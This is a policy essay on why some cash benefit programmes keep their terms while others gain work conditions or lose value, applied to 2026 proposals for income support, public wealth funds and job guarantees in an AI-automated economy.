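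Deservingness does not easily explain the decline of unemployment insurance, because most people who claim it have worked and did not choose to lose their jobs. State financing probably explains more of the decline. States pay for the benefits by taxing employers, and several cut benefits to keep those taxes low. Deservingness also does not explain why Canadian parents without jobs receive a full child benefit while American parents without earnings get no child tax credit, since children are equally blameless in both countries.

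### Avoiding blame and claiming credit

In *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, Pierson (1996) builds on his earlier point that recipients notice a cut while taxpayers hardly notice the saving. People also react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. A government that wants to cut benefits will therefore try to avoid blame. It can make the cut hard to see or trace, compensate the groups that matter most at elections, set groups of recipients against one another, or persuade opponents to share responsibility.

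Sweden shows that governments can be cautious about cutting benefits even in a crisis. In four years its budget went from the largest surplus among rich countries to the largest deficit. The centre-right coalition that took office in 1991 cut unemployment benefit from 90% to 80% of former pay and froze child allowances, but it kept the basic system and sought agreement with the Social Democrats, who still won the 1994 election after promising to close the deficit mainly by raising taxes.

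Several cases fit this account closely. Canada's government dropped its limit on indexing pensions when pensioners objected, but kept the same limit on family allowances. Iranian governments could not openly abolish their cash payment, so most of the cut came through inflation. The American pension cut of 1983 applied in full only to people who would turn 62 about forty years later.

Blame avoidance does not explain measures that politicians wanted the public to notice. Bill Clinton campaigned on ending welfare as Americans knew it, Friedrich Merz on abolishing Bürgergeld, and sponsors of the state bans advertised them as a defence of work. All of these measures affected working-age people on low incomes. Pierson allowed for this in 1996, when he wrote that the long-term unemployed, especially young people and immigrants, could become targets in Germany. The two theories therefore explain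 the cases best together. Politicians hide cuts to groups that voters think deserve help, but may advertise cuts to those seen as undeserving.

### Programmes that create their own defenders

A payment can also change its recipients' political behaviour, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. In the 1950s, when Social Security benefits were small and many old people received none, older Americans were less active in politics than younger ones. As the programme grew, it gave them income, free time and a shared interest in what Congress did. By the late 1980s, according to Pierson, the American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and 1,300 staff.

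*Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell 2002) provides the best evidence that the benefit itself affected pensioners' political activity. Political activity normally rises with income, but activity about Social Security falls as income rises. Poorer pensioners write more letters about it and are more likely to vote and donate with it in mind. Campbell attributes this partly to their greater dependence on the money. General habits of good citizenship cannot easily explain the pattern, because richer pensioners should have more of them.

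Canadian pensioners in 1985 and British pensioners in 2024 behaved as this research would predict. Alaskans did not, or not effectively enough, because the dividend has stayed below the formula amount for eleven years even though almost all of them receive it. A yearly payment worth a few per cent of income may create much weaker loyalty than a monthly pension that many people live on. Poland made its child benefit almost universal in 2016, and the parents who gained did not become more supportive of redistribution.

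Feedback can also work against a programme. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* describes how benefits can affect voting by giving poor people resources and by teaching recipients what to expect from government and whether their voice counts. Recipients learn something different from caseworkers who cut payments over a missed appointment than from a pension that arrives every month. Galvin and Hacker add that drift can deprive a programme's supporters of the resources that kept them organised and push them to build something new beside it. Canada's income-tested credit of 1979 is an example.

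### What separated the payments that kept their terms

With eight cases it is hard to say which feature mattered most, because the features often occur together. Pensioners, for example, have votes, public sympathy, indexation and a legal right to be paid. Pairs of programmes that differ in only a few respects are more informative.

**Recipients' votes.** Canadian pensioners resisted cuts more successfully than parents did in 1985, but they also stood to lose more money. The Alaskan dividend shows that having many recipients is not enough to protect a payment. Votes protected people best when a cut was sudden and reduced money they depended on.

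**The source of the money.** Greenstein finds that American programmes with full federal funding have done better than those that rely on the states. Cash welfare, which became a fixed grant to states, and food stamps, for which states must soon pay more, both support this view. A separate fund gives less protection than it seems to. Alaska's constitution protects the principal but lets the legislature spend the income, and Iran's fuel revenue lost value along with the payment. The alternative to a cut also matters, since richer Alaskans have a reason to prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax.

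**Legal form.** After adjusting for inflation and population, American spending on entitlements and similar programmes grew by 154% between 1979 and 2019. Non-military spending that needs a yearly appropriation grew by 10%, and veterans' health care accounted for almost all of that growth. Housing aid depends on appropriations and reaches about one in four eligible households. The food programme for pregnant women and young children also needs a yearly appropriation, but since the late 1990s Congress has almost always provided enough for everyone who qualifies and applies, partly because research had persuaded both parties that the programme worked.

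Legislators can still change the terms of an entitlement, as Congress did when it widened the food stamp work rule in 2025. Germany's constitution gives stronger protection, because judges can strike down a new law, but they have accepted a work condition and moderate sanctions.

Indexation has preserved the value of SSI's payment, but inflation has eroded the program's asset limit, which is not indexed. Indexing a payment does not protect its other terms, though. Canada's old-age pension rose with prices and still became subject to a clawback.

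The reason for paying people best predicts whether they have to work. Governments paid Alaskans as owners of common wealth, Iranians as compensation for higher fuel prices, and pensioners because of their age, and required none of them to work. All three cases of aid given to working-age adults because they were in need had a work condition from the start or acquired one later. But the payments without a work condition were mostly small or went to people who are not expected to work, so the reason may matter less than it appears to.

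The Canada Child Benefit, which is large for poor families, is the best evidence that the reason for a payment matters in its own right. The American Child Tax Credit is the best evidence against this, because Congress also pays it for the sake of children, yet in 2022 restored the rule that gives nothing to a parent without earnings.

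## Payments proposed for an automated economy

In the eight cases, the purpose of a payment best predicted whether governments required work in return. People who propose payments for an automated economy disagree about that purpose. Some want to support workers displaced by AI, so the payments would be based on need, as in cash welfare. Others see AI's profits as common property that everyone should share, as Alaskans see their oil. Most proposals include little detail beyond their purpose, and the most detailed one would leave Congress free to add conditions later.

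### Who would control the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the proposals by how much control citizens would get over the capital that produces the income. It considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and capable robots, where machines could do most paid work and most income might go to whoever owns them.

Trammell and Ho rank the arrangements from weak to strong. In the weakest, which nobody proposes, citizens depend on gifts from rich owners. Under a universal basic income, citizens can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. With a public wealth fund, the state also holds shares, so it can vote on company decisions and collect dividends even if a firm moves abroad. Universal basic capital puts the shares in each citizen's own name. In the strongest, citizens would own particular machines fitted with a switch to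 shut them down. Trammell and Ho include that option mainly to illustrate the principle and warn that it would be very risky if done badly.

The order is approximate. For example, a public fund that voted its shares aggressively could give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders have.

### Cash paid from taxes

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes to pay for long-term income support by taxing the companies involved or raising the tax on capital gains. He does not specify an amount, any conditions or a rule for raising the payment. He expects it to go to "a significant fraction of the labor force" rather than everyone, so someone would have to decide who qualifies.

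The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's essay orders the measures by unemployment rate. At about 5%, it relies on training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts. At 10%, the priority is larger unemployment insurance. Basic income appears only for unprecedented unemployment, alongside wealth funds and shared equity, and Anthropic says it is less certain about that stage. Under this plan, the United States would begin with benefits tied to past work or job search and would later have to replace them with an unconditional payment. That change can be hard to make. In Germany, voters resented even a modest easing of the rules for minimum income.

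Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and owns the AI company xAI, called in April 2026 for "universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". He gave no figure, and news reports differ on who would qualify. The Washington Times (2026) understood him to mean Americans displaced by AI, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* described recurring cheques to every citizen. Only the first version would require officials to decide whether AI caused a person's job loss. *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a British government minister has also called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI.

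### Public funds

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The proposal does not specify an amount or how to fill the fund, and it does not commit anyone to paying a dividend. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as early and exploratory.

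OpenAI also suggests unemployment benefits and wage insurance that expand automatically when job losses from AI pass set thresholds, according to Particle News. An automatic trigger would help the unemployed as indexation helps pensioners, since opponents would need a new law to stop the increases. But the benefits would presumably shrink once the figures improved, and a trigger based on the official unemployment rate would miss people who have stopped looking for work.

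Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest toward writing a fund into law. His bill, released in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of half their shares on AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and they would vote those shares. Sanders's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could at first pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

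Paying out 5 per cent of a $7 trillion fund each year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. That is close to what Alaska paid in 2025. At that rate, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion to pay each person $12,000 a year.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* provides that 5% of the fund's value is "authorized to be appropriated" each year, which permits the spending but still requires Congress to appropriate the money. This is much weaker than the promise in Sanders's summary that the bill would "guarantee" that everyone benefits. Congress could divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. The clause sets no amount per person and does not rule out an income test or a work condition. In the bill's findings, Sanders cites Alaska's recent dividends as a precedent.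 Yearly appropriation allowed those dividends to fall, and the bill would adopt the same process.

Two provisions of the bill would make the payment unsteady. The bill averages the fund's value over twelve months, whereas Alaska averages over five years. If AI shares lost half their value and stayed there, the money available would halve within about a year. Distributions also cannot force the fund to sell shares, and many young AI companies pay no dividends. The fund might therefore have little cash to distribute unless the commissioners chose to sell shares or used their votes to demand dividends.

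James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas in 2026, campaigned on a similar "AI dividend". Knight (2026) quotes him in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* demanding "our royalty checks" for the human ingenuity on which the companies built their products. Royalties are paid to owners, so legislators have little reason to ask whether the owners have jobs.

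A payment called a "dividend" can still quickly gain conditions. In September 2026 President Trump promised every American adult $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress. The plan was unrelated to AI, but he compared the money to a company's payments to its shareholders. Within an hour, Vice President JD Vance suggested the wealthy would not receive it, according to Fortune's *Trump tries to bribe Americans to vote Republican with promise of $5,000* (2026). ABC News' *Trump defends proposed $5,000 dividend as 'reward'* (2026) reports that Trump later called the money a reward for voters. Congress would have to approve any such payment.

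### Ownership, and jobs instead of money

OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to fund the OpenResearch cash trial, but in a spring 2026 interview he said he believed in basic income less than he once had. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as now wanting collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else", where compute means processing power for running AI. He still thinks a fixed payment can be useful, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*.

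The shares he names can be sold for cash or held for dividends. The other form, an allowance of compute, is closer to Iran's food credit, because people could spend it only on AI unless they were allowed to sell it. Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind would make people depend on companies for what citizens should get through public law.

Altman had described a fuller design in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The government would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and would also tax privately held land. All adults would receive money and shares from the fund and could spend the money as they liked. He thought a constitutional amendment should limit the tax rates so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. The record of existing payments gives more reason to worry that payments will grow too slowly than too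 fast.

Anthropic proposes to expand the investment accounts that Congress created for newborns in 2025 and to let them hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. According to Tom's Hardware, Vance said that Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this to paying out cash afterwards.

Some Democrats would respond to job losses by creating jobs. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would create a federal agency to employ people, according to his House office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens (units of text) their models process and 3% of their AI revenue. The rates would rise when unemployment went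 above 5%. The jobs would include construction, child care and care for older people. Casar argues in The American Prospect that most Americans want the chance to work hard at a worthwhile job. The House of Representatives sent his bill to two committees.

A job programme requires work by definition, but unlike the food stamp time limit, it also supplies the work. It resembles the guaranteed jobs that the Senate Finance Committee preferred to Nixon's guaranteed income in 1972.

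| Proposal | What people would get | Conditions | How the amount would change | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's income support | Cash for much of the labour force, no amount | Not stated | Not stated | Germany's minimum income |
| Musk's "high income" | Federal cheques, no amount | Not stated | Not stated; he expects no inflation | Iran's cash payment |
| OpenAI's fund | Returns paid to every citizen, no amount | None mentioned | With the fund's returns | Alaska's dividend |
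| Sanders's fund | Over $1,000 a year at first | Left to Congress | 5% of the fund's value, if Congress appropriates it | Alaska since 2016 |
| Altman's ownership | Shares or compute, no amount | Not stated | With the value of the assets | The newborns' investment accounts |
| Casar's bill | A job | Work | Tax rates rise with unemployment | The Senate's 1972 jobs plan |

### What a payment is worth after ten years

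The proposals for tax-funded cash payments leave out the rule that has mattered most to the value of existing payments. Suppose a government starts paying $1,000 a month in an economy with a constant population, where prices rise by 3% a year and total output in dollars grows by 10%. Real growth is then almost 7% a year, far above normal but well within what AI developers expect.

If prices rise 3% a year and output grows 10% a year, then after ten years prices are 1.03¹⁰ = 1.344 times their starting level and output is 1.10¹⁰ = 2.594 times its own. A payment fixed in dollars then buys 1 ÷ 1.344 = 74% of what it bought at first, and its share of output is 1 ÷ 2.594 = 39% of the original share.

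| Type of payment | Amount after ten years | Purchasing power | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | $1,000 | 74% | 39% |
| Tied to prices | $1,344 | 100% | 52% |
| Tied to output | $2,594 | 193% | 100% |

Tying the payment to prices only protects people from getting poorer. The recipient in the middle row can buy the same goods as before, while average income has nearly doubled. This gap matters most for things whose supply cannot grow much, such as housing in popular cities, because richer buyers push up the price.

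In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government stopped raising Britain's basic state pension in line with earnings and began raising it only with prices. The pension kept its purchasing power, but by the late 2000s it had fallen from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. The link to earnings returned in 2011. Linking payments to earnings would be a poor choice in an automated economy, because wages could stagnate while output soared.

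Musk thinks the problem will not arise, because machines will produce goods faster than the money supply grows. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) agrees that AI will push prices down. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, grants that the prediction could come true but calls it naive. Even if it did, a fixed payment would lag behind output. If prices fell by 3% a year while real output grew as in the example, the $1,000 would buy 36% more after ten years, but its share of output would be only 70% of what it was.

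A payment tied to output keeps people's share of a growing economy, and its cost stays constant as a share of output. It also falls in a recession, when people need it most, unless the law prevents this. Payments from a fund follow the value of its assets, which could rise much faster than output if AI companies take a growing share of profits, but could also collapse.

### The case for looser conditions

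Mass job loss would weaken the main justification for work tests. A job-search requirement can affect who gets a vacancy and how quickly, but if there are ten vacancies for every hundred people looking, it cannot place the other ninety, however strictly officials enforce it. The German judges tied work duties to getting people out of need, and Congress twice suspended the food stamp time limit when many jobs were lost.

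More voters would also depend on the payment or expect to, which could lead them to favor a larger one. In the previous section's invented society, middle earners had a one-in-ten chance of being out of work and preferred a 10% tax to fund a benefit for people without earnings. If the chance rises to three in ten, they prefer a 30% tax. Total earnings fall to $3.1 million because fewer people work, but the tax raises $930,000, or about $19,400 for each of the 48 people without earnings, up from $10,280.

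That result depends on the risk being widely spread. If AI removed the jobs of only one group, such as office workers under 30, the median voter's risk and preferred tax would hardly change. Job losses that spread slowly across occupations might never make a majority feel exposed at the same time.

The unemployed would seem less to blame for being out of work, because it is harder to accuse people of laziness when a machine has taken over their whole occupation. But sympathy for people who have just lost a job may not extend to those who have been out of work for ten years, or to young people who have never had a job.

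### What surveys show

Surveys give only modest support to the idea that automation will make people want unconditional payments. In a Gallup poll published in 2018, 48% of Americans supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Two years later, the Pew Research Center asked about $1,000 a month for every adult citizen, without mentioning automation, and 45% were in favour. The questions differ in other ways too, but mentioning AI evidently did not produce a large majority.

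Using surveys from 17 European countries, the political scientists Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found that people in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more likely to favour redistribution. But Clau Dermont and David Weisstanner found that people at higher risk from automation were no more in favour of a basic income than others. In Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found considerable support for slowing down technological change, which compensates nobody but may keep people in work.

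In an experiment, Baobao Zhang showed some American respondents information about the threat of automation. They became more worried about jobs than respondents who had not seen it, but their preferences about what the government should do did not change. Reading about a threat affects people much less than losing a job, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would react after several years of high unemployment.

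In 2016, 77% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to put an unconditional basic income into the constitution. In October 2025, Hamburg voters rejected even a pilot, by about 63% to 37%. Neither place had mass unemployment, and the Swiss campaigners had suggested an expensive 2,500 francs a month.

### Tests that need no jobs

If a government cannot require people to find work, it can attach other conditions to income support. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the best-known scheme of this kind in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996). Everyone who takes part in society would receive the same amount, with no income test. This would include employees, the self-employed, and people who are retired, ill, disabled or available for work. It would also include students on approved courses, people caring for children or frail relatives, and volunteers in recognised organisations.

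Atkinson thought voters would not accept basic income because it required nothing of recipients, and that its supporters should accept a requirement in order to abolish the means test. His idea has particular appeal in an automated economy because people can care for others, study and volunteer however few jobs there are. It also addresses the worry, shared by Amodei, that people will need purpose as well as money.

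Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton, in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007), argued that nobody could administer a participation income well. If officials check participation loosely, the condition means little, and voters who wanted reciprocity will object. If they check it seriously, they have to inspect how millions of people care for relatives or volunteer, which is expensive and leads to many wrong refusals. If 200 million adults had to prove participation and 3% failed only because of the paperwork, six million people would lose a payment they had qualified for.

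Participation income requires someone to approve the courses and organisations that qualify. A later government could shorten the list without changing the amount or the law's general wording, which is conversion in Hacker's sense. The scheme would be generous under a sympathetic government but could become a broad system of supervision under another.

Governments could also restrict how people spend their payments, even if there were no jobs. From 2016, Australia put 80% of the working-age benefits of people in selected areas onto a cashless debit card that could not be used to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. The first sites were Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia, where most of the people affected were Indigenous. The government called the card a trial but extended it to new regions, and it eventually covered more than 17,000 people.

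In 2017 a government-commissioned evaluation reported less drinking and gambling, based mainly on participants' own accounts. The Australian National Audit Office concluded in 2018 that weak monitoring of the trial made it difficult to tell whether social harm had fallen. In 2022 it found that the department still had not shown that the card was achieving its aims. A new Labor government ended the scheme in early 2023 but kept a similar form of income management in the Northern Territory and some other places.

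The card's history supports both sides. Australian governments restricted how poor people could spend their money for seven years without good evidence that this worked, and expanded the restriction after auditors questioned it. But they never extended it to most recipients or to pensioners, and a change of government was enough to end it. A card that covered most voters would have met far more opposition.

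### Dependence and leverage

When people depend on a payment, whoever runs it gains power over them, even if no one intends to use that power. This can happen through administration alone, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

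The method fails for anyone whose income varies. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen without wages, so the system treated such people as having hidden income and owing money. They then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

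The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after learning of alleged debts. In a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to repay or cancel about A$1.8 billion in debts for more than 400,000 people. The commission found that the scheme had cost the government over A$500 million more than it saved.

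Australia's benefits were entitlements, and Parliament did not change their conditions. Under Robodebt, officials moved the burden of proof onto recipients, and software let them do it on a scale that human caseworkers could not have managed. The government abandoned income averaging in November 2019, after Robodebt had run for more than four years and been challenged in the Federal Court. Better AI would avoid the crude averaging, but it would also make it easy to check any condition a government imposed, every day and for everyone.

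Officials can also deliberately exploit people's dependence on state support. Hungary expanded its public works programme after 2010 and made it hard for unemployed people to refuse a place. By 2016 the programme employed more than 200,000 people, and local mayors usually decided who got the work. Isabela Mares and Lauren Young, in *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019), found that mayors and their allies in rural Hungary used the threat of exclusion to influence how people voted. An unconditional universal payment would remove that threat because nobody local could withhold it, but a participation income that required local approval could bring it back.

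### The Gulf states

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closest to a society in which the state has plenty of money and little need for its citizens' labour. In Qatar, foreigners make up about 95% of the workforce. For decades, citizens there and in Kuwait have received free or cheap services, housing help and well-paid government jobs, and have paid little or no income tax. This is good evidence that a state can keep supporting people whose work it hardly needs.

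However, the support often comes as a job. The state employs most Kuwaiti citizens who work, frequently in posts with little to do. Governments there could have paid the same money as a dividend, as the political scientist Steffen Hertog has proposed, but they have kept paying it as wages. This suggests that a work condition can long outlast the need for the work.

Saudi Arabia attached conditions to its newer payments. In 2011 it introduced a benefit of 2,000 riyals ($533) a month for young jobseekers. More than a million people claimed it, most of them women. Recipients could collect it for up to a year, and lost part of it if they failed to update their details online each week. The Citizen Account, which began in December 2017 to offset higher energy prices and a new sales tax, pays less as household income rises.

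Gulf governments have also become more generous when in political danger, since people who cannot strike effectively can still frighten a government by protesting. In January 2011, days after protesters drove Tunisia's president from power, Kuwait announced 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and free basic food for more than a year, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. Over the next two months, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in spending.

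But the rulers also control who counts as a citizen. Bahrain revoked the nationality of 31 people in 2012, including opposition politicians. Kuwait did the same to several government critics in 2014, and in 2024 it began a much larger campaign against people it said had acquired citizenship improperly. People who lose their nationality can also lose the benefits that depend on it, so a state that can revoke the citizenship of people whose conduct it dislikes doesn't need to attach a conduct condition to its payments.

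The Gulf states were not democracies before the oil money arrived, so they cannot show that a democracy would become like them.

### Losing the power to strike

Workers have had power beyond the vote because they could stop working. Trammell and Ho set out an argument that this power helps explain why democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution. Factories brought workers together in cities and employers needed them to read, which made it easier to organise strikes for political rights. If robots do the work, employers lose nothing from a strike. The rich could then stop paying for everyone else, or pay only on their own terms.

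Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, mainly the elderly but also disabled and destitute people. They see no law that rules out continuing such transfers indefinitely. Tax collection works on a similar basis today. If one rich person evades tax, the others in effect act together against the evader, because their taxes fund the courts that enforce the law. Trammell and Ho still accept that people may want a stronger guarantee than such an understanding among the wealthy.

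Their reply is convincing on whether payments would survive but addresses their terms less fully. Canadian pensioners defeated the pension cut proposed in the 1985 budget without strikes, because they had votes, public sympathy and a prime minister who feared losing both. But most people who pay for pensions expect to draw one, whereas the owners of automated companies would not expect to need a basic income. Governments have also been strictest with working-age adults without jobs, the group that would grow in an automated economy.

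Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when governments no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, partly because low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for representation. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over very long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies.

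The dispute is unsettled, but Norway shows that the outcome is not inevitable. It was a stable democracy with strong unions when it found oil, and it has kept its elections and its welfare state. If the comparison between oil and automation holds, the institutions a country has when its workers lose their bargaining power may matter more than the loss itself.

Another argument is that companies will want people to have money because they need customers. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, making this point. The argument holds in a slump, when factories stand idle for lack of buyers, but is generally weak. If the government taxes owners by $100 and gives the money to people who spend it on the owners' products, the owners get the $100 back but have given up $100 worth of goods, so they would be better off without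 the transfer.

### Putting the payment out of reach

A constitutional right is the strongest legal protection for a payment, but its effect depends on the wording. Germany's constitution protects a dignified minimum but has not prevented work conditions. The Swiss initiative of 2016 would have guaranteed an unconditional income but left its level and financing to ordinary law, so a hostile parliament could have made the payment tiny. To prevent the kinds of changes made to existing payments, a clause would have to ban conditions, define who qualifies, fix how the amount rises and make payment automatic.

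Such a clause would be hard to pass, because amending the US constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. It would also be hard to get right in advance, since nobody knows how fast an automated economy would grow. A fixed dollar amount would soon be far too high or far too low, so a share of output would be safer.

An ordinary entitlement is much weaker, even if people have paid for it. Ephram Nestor paid into Social Security for 19 years. In 1956 the United States deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and his pension stopped under a 1954 law. Congress had in effect added a condition on conduct after his party membership and most of his contributions. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four, ruling that a worker's interest in future benefits is not the kind of property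 right the Constitution protects.

The main political advantage of universal basic capital over a public fund like Alaska's is that people hold the assets in their own names. The US government must pay compensation if it takes private property, but citizens own no part of Alaska's fund that they could defend in court. Shareholders' dividends also don't need an official's approval or a new law each year.

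Trammell and Ho give reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of a cash income that people could use to buy it. People might save too little or invest badly, and widely spread ownership could protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. A large fund can also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

Governments have sometimes taken control of savings held in individual accounts. Argentina took over its private pension funds in 2008. In 2010, Hungary told around three million people that they would stop earning state pension rights unless they moved their private pension savings to the state, and nearly all of them did. Poland transferred about half of its private pension funds' assets to the state system in 2014. These savings were compulsory and heavily regulated, as a state grant of capital probably would be.

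People can also lose the assets by selling them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply during extreme inflation, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also keep people from using the capital in an emergency.

The amounts needed are also large. If investments earn 4% a year after inflation, a person needs $300,000 invested to receive $12,000 a year without using up the capital. The $1,000 that the United States now gives newborns would yield $40 a year. Protections for assets that people already own would not help children born later, who would need a new grant.
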